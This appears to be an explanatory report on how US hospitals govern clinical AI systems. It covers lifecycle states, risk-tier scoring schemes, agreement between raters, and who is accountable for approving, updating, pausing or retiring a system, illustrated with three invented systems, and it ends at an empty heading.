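# Who May Approve, Promote, Pause or Retire a Hospital AI System

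## The decisions a hospital makes about an AI system

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which patients will get worse, to help read scans, to draft clinical notes and, more recently, to carry out tasks inside the medical record. Someone has to decide whether staff may try a tool, whether it enters routine care, whether to accept a new version, and when to switch it off. In the United States, most of these decisions fall to the hospital because federal regulators review only some tools and no agency vets the rest.

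Here, "AI system" means the model together with its settings, data feeds, surrounding software and place in the clinical workflow. The definition is this broad because predictions can go wrong even when nobody has changed the model, for example when a laboratory starts reporting a blood test that the model relies on in different units.

### What the systems do and how common they are

Prediction tools have been in hospitals longest. They use a patient's electronic health record (EHR) to produce a score or an alert, for example about the patient's risk of falling or of being readmitted within a month of discharge. Imaging tools help clinicians interpret X-rays and scans. Surveys count both as predictive AI, which *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* defines as models that find patterns and estimate the likelihood of an outcome. Generative AI produces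 new text, images or sound. Its most common form in hospitals is the note-writing tool, which vendors call "ambient" documentation. This software records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note for the clinician to review.

Agents also act on what they have heard or read. For example, Hyperscribe, made by the health-record company Canvas Medical, listens to a visit and turns it into structured entries in the patient's chart. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, by Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Canvas, describes how it works and how it fails. In one case, a clinician found that when a patient talked about their father's psychiatric problems, the software had recorded them as the patient's own. A reader may catch such a mistake in prose, but it is arguably worse in a structured entry because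 other software can use it.

Many note-writing tools and agents are built on a base model, a general-purpose model that often comes from another company. Hyperscribe used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shah and colleagues scored seven versions of it on 823 cases. The first four had median scores of 83% to 84%, despite changes to the prompts and data formats. The next three scored about 95%, and the jump coincided with newer base models. The change was an improvement this time, but it came largely from outside the vendor's own engineering.

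The fullest count of hospital AI use comes from the American Hospital Association's 2025 survey. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country. They found that 81% used some kind of AI. The share using generative AI rose from 32% the year before to 77%, overtaking predictive AI (69% in the paper's table, 66% in its text) for the first time. The most common use was writing notes, at 73% of hospitals, followed by predicting risks for inpatients, at 70%. AI helped interpret images at 55% of hospitals, supported clinical decisions at 54% and recommended treatments at 41%. A hospital that used AI reported about nine of the survey's sixteen uses. The survey lists kinds of use rather than products, so the number of separate products may well be higher.

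Most of this software comes from outside the hospital. Among hospitals that used AI, 88% had tools from third-party developers and 75% had tools from their EHR vendor. About half also reported developing their own tools, though Richwine and colleagues suspect that this mostly means adapting commercial models, for instance by writing prompts. The market for note-writing tools is concentrated. According to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), 62.6% of the 2,784 hospitals using the EHR of Epic, the largest vendor, belonged by June 2025 to a health system that had adopted or was installing a note-writing tool. Three products made up more than 80% of those installations, so one company's update can reach hundreds of hospitals.

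Other surveys give somewhat different levels of use. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* summarises a market-research firm's poll of 120 health systems, which found that 75% used at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59% in 2025. The hospital association's survey also shows use rising, and it is the better guide to the level because it is much larger.

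The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports a headline figure of 81% among physicians, which combines the 72% who use at least one AI application in their practice with the 9% who are unsure which ones their practice offers. The 9% may be the more useful number for anyone drawing up a hospital's list of AI systems. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November 2026, more than half of physicians in a survey by the physicians' network Doximity said they used AI every day.

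Hospitals are warier of systems that act alone. In a November 2025 survey released by Carta Healthcare, a vendor, health-care leaders considered unsupervised AI risky where the clinical stakes are high, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*.

### Three systems at one hospital

An invented hospital makes the decisions easier to follow. It admits 20,000 patients a year and has three AI systems, also invented.

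The first is an appointment-reminder system, which texts patients before an outpatient visit. When it fails, the usual result is a missed appointment.

The second is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. The alert monitors the records of admitted patients and warns staff when the pattern looks like sepsis. A nurse or physician then examines the patient and decides what to do.

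The third is an insulin-dosing agent, which uses a patient's blood-sugar measurements to work out the next dose of insulin. Too much insulin can cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar within hours. The agent's autonomy level is how far it may go without a person approving each dose. At a low level, it suggests a dose and a nurse or physician confirms it, while at a high level it changes the dose itself. The same software can run at either level, so the hospital has to choose.

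Of the 20,000 patients, 6% have sepsis, which is 1,200 cases a year, or 100 a month. The sepsis alert catches 80% of them (its sensitivity), so it finds 80 cases a month and misses 20. Only 25% of its alerts are correct (its positive predictive value), so it produces 80 ÷ 0.25 = 320 alerts a month, of which 240 are for patients who do not have sepsis. Staff therefore see ten or eleven alerts a day, seven or eight of them false.

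The hospital admits about 1,667 patients a month, and about 1,567 of them do not have sepsis. If the alert fires at most once per patient, it fires wrongly for 240 of the 1,567, or about 15%.

### The states of a system and the decisions between them

Each of the three systems is always in one of six states. Staff know from its state what the system may currently do, and only a decision can change that state.

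| State | What it means | Decisions open to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Someone has asked for the system, and it does not yet run on live data | Allow a silent run, or refuse |
| Silent run | The system runs on live data, but the staff who treat patients do not see its output | Approve a pilot, extend the silent run, or stop |
| Pilot | Staff use the system in real care, within limits of place, time and number of patients, under an approval that expires | Promote to routine use, renew the pilot, or end it |
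| Routine use | The system is part of normal care wherever its approval applies | Accept or refuse updates, pause, or retire |
| Paused | The system is off and staff work without it | Restart, or retire |
| Retired | The hospital has removed the system for good and dealt with its access, data feeds and records | None; bringing it back takes a new proposal |

A silent run poses little risk. The sepsis alert can score every admitted patient for some months while doctors and nurses work as before, and the hospital can then count how many real cases it would have caught. The hospital still needs a pilot, perhaps on two wards for three months, to see how staff behave once they receive the alerts. Promotion, the decision to move a system from pilot to routine use, then rests on evidence from the hospital's own patients and staff.

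Some systems need more scrutiny than others at each step, so a risk tier (low, medium, high or critical) sets how much review a system gets and who decides on it. Few people would want a committee to spend several meetings on the appointment-texting system, or a single manager to approve the insulin agent.

A pause has to happen faster than the other decisions, so the hospital grants named people stop power in advance, which is the authority to pause a system without waiting for a committee. Stop power is of little use if the work can't continue, so each system also needs a fallback procedure, a written and practised way of doing the work while the system is off. For the insulin agent, nurses and physicians must still be able to dose from a written protocol.

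A system can also start to behave differently while its state stays the same. A material change is any change that could alter what the system outputs or does for patients, such as a new model version or a different threshold for the sepsis alert. When the vendor gives notice, the hospital can decide whether to accept the change. An unannounced change is a material change made without notice, so the hospital has no chance to decide. Drift is a change in performance that happens because patients, data or practice have changed while the model has not. For example, the sepsis alert might drift if the hospital opened a cancer ward. A reference test set, a fixed set of cases that the hospital runs repeatedly, helps distinguish unannounced changes from drift. If the system's answers to these cases shift by more than its normal variation, someone has probably changed the system. If the answers hold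 steady while results on current patients get worse, drift is the more likely cause.

This sequence starts with a proposal, but some AI systems enter a hospital without one. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) warns that a vendor can add an AI feature to existing software through an automatic update, with no purchase or start-up event. Staff also bring in outside tools on their own devices. In both cases, a system is in use on patients although nobody decided that it should be. The guide's remedy begins with an inventory of every AI system, including those inside medical devices and older applications. A hospital that finds an unlisted system can then treat it as proposed and keep it off until someone has reviewed it.

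### Why the hospital has to decide

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device and authorises it for a stated use. Its public list of AI-enabled devices has more than 1,000 entries, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council cautions that the list may be incomplete. Many hospital tools, including the appointment texter, are not medical devices. FDA oversight of clinical tools also has a gap. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) attribute part of this gap to the FDA's choice to focus enforcement on automated tools that operate without a physician's involvement.

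Two other sets of federal rules affect hospital AI indirectly, though neither amounts to a test of the product. The health department's technology office has required transparency about decision-support software, but the department has proposed dropping some of those requirements. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the largest public insurance programmes, set conditions on quality and medical oversight that may apply when a hospital uses AI.

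Even a full FDA review would leave open whether an AI system works well enough at a particular hospital. Suppose a second hospital buys the same sepsis alert and it performs identically, catching 80% of sepsis cases and firing wrongly for 15% of other patients. The second hospital also admits 1,667 patients a month, but only 3% of them, or 50, have sepsis. The alert catches 40 of these cases and gives about 243 false alarms, so only one alert in seven is right, compared with one in four at the first hospital. Nurses at the second hospital will find the alert much less believable and may start to ignore it.

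Hospitals also differ in their data and working habits. The main American guidance on the subject, the Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, notes that fitting even an FDA-approved tool into existing workflows can lead to errors. It adds that tools from outside developers may lack consistent external review, especially in the setting where a hospital uses them, and concludes that local monitoring is critical.

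Estimates of how many hospitals do such checks depend on what is counted. A federal data brief by ONC, the health department's technology office, found that in 2024, among hospitals with predictive AI, 82% had evaluated models for accuracy, 74% had evaluated them for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored them after launch. Palmieri and colleagues cite an earlier study with lower figures, in which 61% of hospitals had tested for accuracy and 44% for bias on their own data. ONC's figures include hospitals that checked only a few of their models. Its 2023 shares for hospitals that had checked all or most of their models were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, very close to the earlier study's figures. By 2024 those shares had risen to 71% and 57%. This stricter count is more trustworthy because it excludes, for example, a hospital that checked only two of its dozen models.

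Palmieri and colleagues doubt that thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same evaluation. Hospitals do not have to assess a new physician's competence from scratch, because state licensing already covers much of it, but AI has no equivalent licensing body. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms, an idea the Biden administration was aligned with and the Trump administration opposes. Local evaluation is also harder for small hospitals. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and these may be unable to carry out a bias audit. This is a good argument for shared testing of a model's general behavior, but a weaker one against local testing, because no laboratory can know how common sepsis is on a particular hospital's wards or how its nurses respond to an alert.

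### Who already holds authority

A hospital already has roles and committees to which it can assign these decisions. The board bears final responsibility for the institution and sets how much risk it will accept. The chief medical officer leads the physicians and speaks for clinical practice. The chief information officer runs the computer systems, and the chief information security officer protects them from attack. The privacy officer ensures that the hospital uses patient data lawfully. Medical staff committees oversee particular areas of clinical work. For example, a pharmacy and therapeutics committee governs how the hospital uses medicines, and a quality and patient safety committee follows up on errors and harm. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to fit AI governance into these bodies and provides a detailed table of each role's responsibilities.

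The insulin agent doses a medicine, runs on the hospital's network and reads patient data, so at least four of these authorities have grounds to make decisions about it. In ONC's survey, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI said that more than one person or body was accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four.

A decision right is the written authority of a named role or body to make a particular decision, such as promoting the sepsis alert. The accountable role is the one role that answers for that decision, as distinct from those who do the work or give advice. The system owner is the named person who answers for one AI system in daily use. A nurse should be able to call this person when the alert starts misfiring.

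### The American guides and how far they bind

Four documents or programmes shape how US hospitals make these arrangements. None of them is law.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American health-care organisations, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership body of health systems, patient groups and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. It covers scheduling and billing as well as diagnosis, so it applies even to the system that texts patients about appointments. In its announcement, CHAI (2025) described it as guidance for internal governance, which each organisation should interpret flexibly. The guidance contains no assessment of whether any product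 works.

CHAI's playbooks followed on 27 May 2026. They turn the guidance into baseline controls in eight areas, including policy, organisational structure, managing a system through its life, and dealing with vendors. CHAI (2026) again let each hospital decide how to adapt them, and presented them as a route to a certificate that the Joint Commission was about to offer.

That certification opened in June 2026, and by July Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey system, had become the first health system to earn it. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that it is voluntary and certifies hospitals and health systems for their governance, safeguards, monitoring and training. It does not certify AI products, so it is evidence of how a hospital manages its sepsis alert but not direct evidence of how well the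 alert works.

The fourth document is the May 2026 guide from the Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC), a coalition of private health-care organisations that advises the government on threats to the sector. The HSCC's cybersecurity group, which has almost 500 members, wrote the guide. It focuses on cybersecurity and covers clinical safety and ethics only where they overlap with it. The HSCC states that using the guide is voluntary. The word "must", which appears often, marks a baseline requirement for those who do use it, and the HSCC asks them to turn each requirement into an enforceable internal rule.

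Voluntary AI guidance could become binding through accreditation. Palmieri and colleagues point out that hospitals need accreditation to bill public and private insurers. When they wrote, the Joint Commission had not made its AI guidance part of its accreditation requirements. In May 2026 the HSCC was still telling hospitals to anticipate AI-specific accreditation requirements, which suggests that none existed then.

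Courts may give the guidance some force sooner. Judges hold hospitals and physicians to a standard of reasonable care, and Palmieri and colleagues expect guidance from reputable bodies to inform what counts as reasonable. If the sepsis alert missed a patient who then died, the family's lawyer could ask why the hospital had never tested it on its own patients, as the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend. The physician's lawyer could cite the same guidance to argue that the hospital had the duty to test. A small hospital might answer that it could not afford the testing, and Palmieri and colleagues think courts may take that into account.

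## Sorting AI systems into risk tiers

A system's risk tier determines how thoroughly the hospital reviews it, who decides, and how soon the next review takes place. In the HSCC's policy template, a low-tier system needs only a light assessment, an inventory entry and standard IT controls. A critical system needs a full assessment, committee approval, continuous monitoring and an incident response plan.

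For agents, the tier also affects how much a person has to approve. The HSCC recommends that a person approve every consequential action of a critical-tier agent, one at a time. For high-tier agents, it more loosely recommends approval of "categories" of action and a log of each one. A hospital could read that as letting one approval cover all insulin changes of up to two units. Medium-tier agents may carry out routine actions that someone approved beforehand, with periodic human review.

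A hospital should correct the template's review schedule before copying it. The template calls for yearly reassessment of critical and moderate systems and "biannual" reassessment of high-tier ones. High-tier systems would therefore be reviewed more often than critical ones if "biannual" means twice a year, or less often than moderate ones if it means every two years. The HSCC's separate schedule for reviewing vendors' performance would also work for the systems, and its intervals are in a sensible order: quarterly for critical, half-yearly for high, yearly for medium and at contract renewal for low.

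### A five-item score

The HSCC also offers a scoring template, in which someone rates the system from 0 to 3 on each of five items and adds up the points. A total of 0 to 4 suggests the low tier, 5 to 8 medium, 9 to 12 high and 13 to 15 critical. The three systems at the invented hospital score as follows, with the insulin agent in the mode where it changes doses itself.

| Item | Meaning of 0 and of 3 | Reminder texter | Sepsis alert | Insulin agent |
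|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety impact | None; high and direct | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Influence over clinical decisions | None; drives the decision | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Autonomy | A person keeps full control; the system acts alone | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Data sensitivity | None; patient data at scale, or highly sensitive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Equity and bias risk | Minimal; high impact on a population | 1 | 2 | 1 |
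| **Total and tier** | | **6, medium** | **9, high** | **12, high** |

The autonomy points come from a five-level scale. At Level 1 (no points), the software supports a person who keeps full control. The HSCC gives clinical alerts as an example, so the sepsis alert belongs here. At Level 2 (one point), the software does complex work but a person must approve its actions. At Level 3 (two points), it acts within set bounds while a person supervises. At Level 4 (three points), it acts independently and refers only exceptional cases to a person. Level 5 (also three points) has no human oversight, and the HSCC regards it as theoretical in clinical care. The texter sends its messages without a person's approval, so it belongs at Level 4.

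The equity scores depend the most on the rater's judgment. The texter gets 1 because patients who have no mobile phone, or who read another language, may miss their reminders. The sepsis alert gets 2 on the assumption that it works less well for some groups of patients. A rater who thought this was only possible would give it 1, which would lower its total to 8 and put it in the medium tier. The insulin agent is also one point away from a different tier.

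Even so, a simple score has several advantages. A hospital with dozens of systems can't hold a long debate about each one, and five ratings take little time. Every sponsor answers the same questions, so the tier depends less on who takes part in the decision. The score sheet also shows where two people disagree. Mistakes near the bottom of the scale do little harm. If the texter belongs in the low tier, the hospital has wasted a few hours on it.

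### How a total can hide a lethal hazard

Mistakes near the top of the scale are more serious. The insulin agent has the highest possible scores for safety impact, influence and autonomy, but is still one point short of critical. Only a higher score for data sensitivity or equity could add that point. If a large health system ran the same agent across all its hospitals, a rater could raise data sensitivity to 3 for "patient data at scale". The agent would then be critical, with 13 points, even though it would be no more dangerous to any one patient than before.

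A system must score at least 13 of the 15 points to be rated critical, so a zero on any single item rules out that rating. An agent that could kill patients but showed no bias between groups would score at most 12 and would not be rated critical.

The total also changes little when a person checks the dose. If a nurse confirms each one, the agent drops to Level 2 and loses two points, for a total of 10, which is still high. In the large health system, the same change would lower the score from 13 to 11. This creates a loop, because the critical tier requires approval of each dose, the approval lowers the score, and the lower tier no longer clearly requires the approval. Scoring a system as it would behave without the safeguard avoids this problem.

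Other additive schemes have the same weakness. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a protocol for AI-enabled immersive psychotherapy, adds up seven factors scored from 0 to 3, including shortages of staff skills and budget. Suppose a clinic pilots a system that chooses exposure exercises by itself for suicidal patients. It gets 3 for clinical risk, 3 for autonomy and 1 for being a single-site pilot. If the clinic has few users, collects minimal data and is well staffed, the total is 7, which puts the system in the tier with the least oversight. Good staffing is a reason to trust the clinic more, but it doesn't make a badly chosen exercise less dangerous.

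The HSCC's policy template uses a different method, a table of criteria for each tier. Its critical tier covers direct clinical decision-making, life-safety uses, FDA-regulated products and large-scale patient data, so the insulin agent is critical. The texter is moderate, the table's word for medium. The sepsis alert is high because it influences clinical work, though it is arguably a life-safety system and therefore critical. The table doesn't specify whether meeting one criterion is enough. If it is, a note-writing tool used on every ward is critical just because of the volume of patient data it handles.

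A hospital that adopted the whole guide would therefore have two different tiers for its insulin agent and would need a rule for which one counts. The criteria table is the better choice here, because a grave hazard can put a system in the top tier on its own. The HSCC applies the same reasoning when it rates a hospital's governance, taking the lowest of three scores as the overall result so that strength in one area can't hide a weakness in another. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* also uses the lowest score and rules out adding scores together. The equivalent for hazards is to let the worst score set the tier.

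### Equations, autonomy and the worst score

Kumar, Sporn and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Healthcare AI Governance*, use an equation. An oversight committee gives each system a value between 0 and 1 for clinical impact (CI), data sensitivity (DS) and operational dependency (OD), which is how far the hospital's work relies on it. The risk score is

R = √(CI² + DS² + OD²)

and there are five tiers: minimal below 0.2, low below 0.4, moderate below 0.6, high below 0.8, and critical from 0.8 upwards.

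Under this method, low values on other factors can't offset a lethal hazard. The insulin agent has a clinical impact of 1, or close to it, so it reaches the top tier whatever its other values. But many less dangerous systems reach it too. A billing program with no clinical impact is rated critical if its data sensitivity is 0.8, and so is a tool with 0.5 on all three factors (R = 0.87). Kumar and colleagues give appointment reminders as an example of minimal risk, but if the texter has values of 0, 0.5 and 0.3, its score of 0.58 makes it moderate.

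They also describe the formula as normalized, which would usually mean dividing by √3 to keep R between 0 and 1, but the printed formula doesn't include that division. Adding it would bring the masking back, because a system with a clinical impact of 1 and zeros elsewhere would score 0.58 and count as moderate.

*Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for AI agents in general, multiplies impact (up to 10) by autonomy (up to 5) and adds a capped score for the tools an agent can use:

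R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

The tool score can't exceed 20, so the maximum is 38. The top tier starts at 28.5 and the bottom tier lies below 15.2. The cap fixes a problem with plain sums, which would give a harmless read-only agent with 60 tools in the paper 32 points, near the top. The formula gives it 9.2. But multiplying by autonomy is a poor fit for clinical alerts. With an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 1, the sepsis alert can score at most 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves it in the bottom tier even though it misses 20 patients with sepsis a month.

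Tiers based on autonomy alone would be even worse, since they would rank the texter above the sepsis alert. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* that oversight should grow with autonomy, clinical consequences and the setting together, though they say their framework still needs testing. The HSCC adds that autonomy levels describe who decides, but not what the software can do. A Level 2 system that can operate other software may be more dangerous than a Level 3 system that can't. The HSCC also cites the FDA's concerns that automation can lead users to trust the output without checking it, pay less attention and lose their manual skills. All of this can happen at Level 2, for example to a nurse who has confirmed the agent's last two hundred doses without finding an error.

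Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, sort AI agents into three risk tiers by their highest score. They rate each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how reversible its actions are and how many people a failure would reach. A single 3 puts an agent in the top tier, high risk, and so does full autonomy. They also calculate an average, but it can't change the tier set by the highest score.

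Access to regulated data scores 3, and health privacy law covers nearly all patient data, so the texter, the sepsis alert and the insulin agent would all be high risk. Liu and colleagues wrote for organisations of every kind, and the rule may separate systems well enough in a bank or a factory. In a hospital, it would put almost everything in one tier, which would not help reviewers decide where to spend their time.

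### Rules that override the score

A hospital can keep the quick score and add a few rules that override it. One such rule could be "any system that can change a dose is critical". It is easy to understand, and it would classify the insulin agent as critical regardless of its points for data and equity.

The most practical definition of "can" is that the system's account has permission to write medication orders. The IT department can check this permission, but it can't check whether nurses really think about each dose before confirming it. The definition also prevents the loop described above, because approval of each dose doesn't lower the tier as long as the permission remains. If the hospital withholds the permission and lets the agent only suggest doses, the agent returns to its score of 10 and the high tier.

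The rule will sometimes be too strict. For example, an agent that renews prescriptions for a mild skin cream would also be classed as critical. The HSCC's policy template allows exceptions if someone requests them in writing, with a justification, compensating safeguards and an expiry date. Requiring such a request for the occasional low-risk agent seems reasonable.

This rule will also miss some systems. The sepsis alert can't change a dose, and it does its worst harm when it fails to go off. A second rule could place any system that scores 3 for patient safety impact in at least the high tier. The sepsis alert would then stay in the high tier even if a rater lowered its equity score to 1.

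| Method | Reminder texter | Sepsis alert | Insulin agent acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSCC score | Medium | High | High |
| HSCC criteria table | Moderate | High, arguably critical | Critical |
| Kumar and colleagues | Moderate | Critical if clinical impact is 0.8 or more | Critical |
| Liu and colleagues (three tiers) | High | High | High |
| HSCC score with both overriding rules | Medium | High | Critical |

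The last row gives the most sensible result, though trying two rules on three invented systems is a limited test. A hospital should test any scheme on its existing systems before adopting it. If the scheme rates half of them as critical, its rules are too broad.

### Whether raters agree

A score makes decisions consistent only if different people give the same system similar marks. Evidence from related tasks suggests they often won't. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, asked 287 nurses at two hospitals to rate the harm in nine written incidents. The nurses' agreement had a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their ratings varied widely when the degree of harm was unclear, as with a mislabelled specimen. People who assign tiers probably have a harder job, because they have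 to imagine incidents that haven't happened.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied employees of a large industrial company who used a web tool to classify their own AI systems under the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk. Of 67 users, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. In an earlier round with 11 people, users struggled with vague terms such as "safety component" and with systems that had many purposes. Several misclassified systems because they considered possible misuse instead of intended purpose. The study didn't measure how often users classified systems correctly.

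A language model might serve as a second rater. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), a model and two of the paper's authors agreed on the AI Act risk class for 85% of 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices. That is encouraging for a 2024 model, but it had only three classes to choose from, and the authors judged it wrong on roughly one use in seven.

Practice and discussion probably help raters agree. For *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation*, five researchers first discussed how to read a scale for hospital hazards, then scored each hazard separately and met twice more to settle their differences. They left out local clinical staff, whom a hospital would want to include. For *Large language models in healthcare*, Ferreira and Rosa (2026) practised together on 100 records, then separately screened 5,520 for a literature review and reached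 a kappa of 0.78. Choosing studies is easier than judging harm, so practice can't explain the whole gap between their kappa and the nurses'.

A hospital could have two people score each system separately and then compare their scores. If they still disagree, the higher tier should apply until someone has evidence for the lower one. The sepsis alert, for example, would stay in the high tier until the hospital had checked how well it works for different groups of patients.

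### Who assigns the tier

The sponsor, the person who wants the system, is usually the first to describe it. The HSCC asks the sponsor to document the system's intended use, autonomy level and preliminary tier. Sponsors know the work best, but they also want quick approval, and they can understate the risk without saying anything plainly false.

The insulin agent's sponsor might call the safety impact "moderate" because nurses watch for low blood sugar, describe the agent as shaping rather than driving decisions, and put it at Level 2 because a nurse can review its doses. The ratings would then be 2, 2, 1, 2 and 1, lowering the total from 12 to 8 and putting the agent in the medium tier. The HSCC would let an agent in that tier carry out pre-approved routine actions with only periodic human review. Most of the nurse review that the sponsor cited to justify the lower score would therefore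 become optional.

The HSCC partly prevents this by classing a system that carries out clinical actions by itself as at least Level 3, even if a person reviews the actions afterwards, because by then they have already happened. Hospitals could apply the same scepticism to the other items by asking for evidence behind every low mark and scoring "unknown" as the higher mark.

Someone other than the sponsor should make the final decision. In the HSCC's table of responsibilities, the security team and the system's business owner do the work, and the chief information security officer is accountable. Clinical leaders and the patient safety officer only advise. This makes sense for a cybersecurity guide, and a security officer is well placed to judge what an attacker could do with the insulin agent. But the agent is most likely to hurt someone through an ordinary dosing error, which a security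 officer has no particular training to judge. The arrangement also fits badly with the HSCC's own principle that clinicians must have real authority, not just an advisory role, in AI decisions that affect care.

For clinical systems, the chief medical officer or a delegate with clinical training is the better person to hold accountable. The security officer and the privacy officer could each raise the tier but not lower it, so nobody could trade a data risk against a clinical one. The security officer could remain accountable for the texter, which has no clinical role.

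### Events that force a new tier

A tier is based on the system as it was reviewed, so it may no longer fit if the system changes. Liu and colleagues call for a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. The HSCC says hospitals should also reconsider the tier after an incident, before the system returns to service, and when live performance differs materially from earlier tests. It also wants hospitals to use clinicians' reports when deciding the tier, including reports of near misses and of times they overruled the system.

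Hospitals should list these changes as events that trigger a review, because the score alone may not reveal them. Suppose an update lets the sepsis alert order blood tests and a first dose of antibiotics by itself. Influence rises to 3 and autonomy to 2, so the total goes from 9 to 12. The system stays in the high tier, even though it now treats patients instead of only issuing warnings. The rule about medication orders would make it critical immediately.

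Small additions can matter as much. If the texter starts answering questions that patients text back about their symptoms, a rater might now give it 2 for safety, 2 for influence, 3 for autonomy, 2 for data and 2 for equity. The total of 11 moves the texter from medium to high risk without anyone buying a new product. If the texter passes those questions to a separate triage agent, Liu and colleagues would give the whole chain the tier of its riskiest member.

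Risk can also rise while the software stays the same. The HSCC warns that staff may lose the skill to do a task by hand after relying on AI for a long time, and it recommends checking this dependence every year. If few nurses on a ward can still dose insulin from the written protocol, an outage is more dangerous than when the hospital first assigned the system's tier.

Requests to lower a tier deserve more suspicion. A sponsor who cites a year without incidents has shown only that serious harm is uncommon, but the tier also has to reflect how bad the harm could be. A better reason is that the system can no longer do something it once could, for instance because the hospital has withdrawn the insulin agent's permission to write orders.

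## Naming the people and committees that decide

A system's risk tier determines how much review it gets, but the hospital still has to name the people who carry out the review and the one person accountable for the result. Drawing on discussions with health systems, developers and regulators, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) concluded in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that clear accountability for individual tools is "often lacking in practice".

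The HSCC's responsibility table separates the people who do the work, the one role that answers for it, the people who give advice before the decision, and the people who only hear about it. When the invented hospital decides whether to promote its sepsis alert, for example, an analyst counts the cases the alert caught, the chief medical officer answers for the decision, the nurse managers of the pilot wards give advice, and the IT help desk learns the start date.

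The adviser's role is the easiest to misunderstand. A nurse manager may believe that an objection stops an AI system's promotion, while the chief medical officer treats the objection as one opinion among several. A written decision right should state whether an adviser can block the decision or only has to be heard.

Someone also has to look after the system between decisions. Joyce and colleagues recommend a business owner, who knows the clinical work, and a technology owner, who knows the tool. Even a product bought from a vendor needs a technology owner inside the hospital, and some health systems give the job to someone in IT. Duke Health names a clinical owner and a model owner for each system. The clinical owner is the natural choice for system owner, the one person staff call about problems. The hospital has to reassign the role when that person changes jobs.

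### The HSCC's table, decision by decision

The table covers 44 activities, five of which matter most here. Several rows include the chief medical information officer (CMIO), usually a physician who oversees clinical software.

| Decision | Do the work | Answer for it | Give advice | Hear about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness for use | Business owner, IT, quality staff | AI governance committee | Chief medical officer or CMIO, security officer, privacy officer, patient safety officer, vendor | Senior management; the board for critical systems |
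| Deployment | IT, clinical informatics | Chief information officer | Security, business owner, clinical leaders, vendor | Senior management, compliance |
| Updates | IT, security, business owner | Chief information officer and security officer | Clinical leaders, quality staff, vendor, data scientists | AI governance committee, compliance |
| Shutdown | Security and IT operations | Security officer for security, chief medical officer for clinical safety | Business owner, privacy officer, patient safety officer | Senior management, AI governance committee, legal |
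| End of life | Business owner, IT, clinical department lead | Chief information officer and chief medical officer or CMIO | Security, compliance, vendor management, patient safety officer | AI governance committee, senior management |

The AI governance committee is accountable for readiness. A hospital that copies this row could make the chair accountable for the committee's decision, so that staff have one person to call at night. The chief medical officer only advises on readiness, although another row makes that officer or the CMIO accountable for clinical validation. The committee could therefore put the sepsis alert into use even if the officer accountable for clinical validation thought the evidence was too weak.

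The chief information officer answers for deployment, which is reasonable because by then the questions are mostly technical, such as whether the version going live is the one the committee approved. However, the table goes straight from readiness to full deployment, so a hospital has to add its own rows for pilot and promotion.

The arrangement works less well for updates, for which the chief information officer and the security officer are jointly accountable and clinical leaders only advise. Suppose the vendor lowers the sepsis alert's threshold, so that it catches 85 of the month's 100 cases instead of 80, but only 15% of its alerts are now correct. Staff would get about 567 alerts a month (85 ÷ 0.15), up from 320. Deciding whether five more cases are worth 247 more alerts requires clinical training that neither accountable officer has. The HSCC treats changes to a generative system's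 prompts separately and makes the AI programme lead accountable for them, with the chief medical officer or CMIO advising on clinical prompts.

The security officer is accountable for a shutdown caused by an attack, and the chief medical officer for one caused by a clinical failure. But if the insulin agent starts doubling doses at two in the morning, nobody may know for hours whether the cause is an intruder or a bad update, and each officer could reasonably wait for the other. Either officer should be able to stop the agent. The chief medical officer should be accountable for the stop whatever the cause, because patients still need their insulin dosed while the agent is stopped.

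The chief information officer and the chief medical officer (or chief medical information officer) share accountability for planning a system's retirement. The hospital can divide this work more clearly by making the chief medical officer accountable for the decision to stop using a clinical system and the chief information officer accountable for removing it.

Seventeen of the 44 activities have more than one accountable role, even counting "chief medical officer or CMIO" as one. The HSCC tells hospitals to adapt the table to their own structure, and choosing a single name for each of those 17 would be a good first step.

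### Who has the final say

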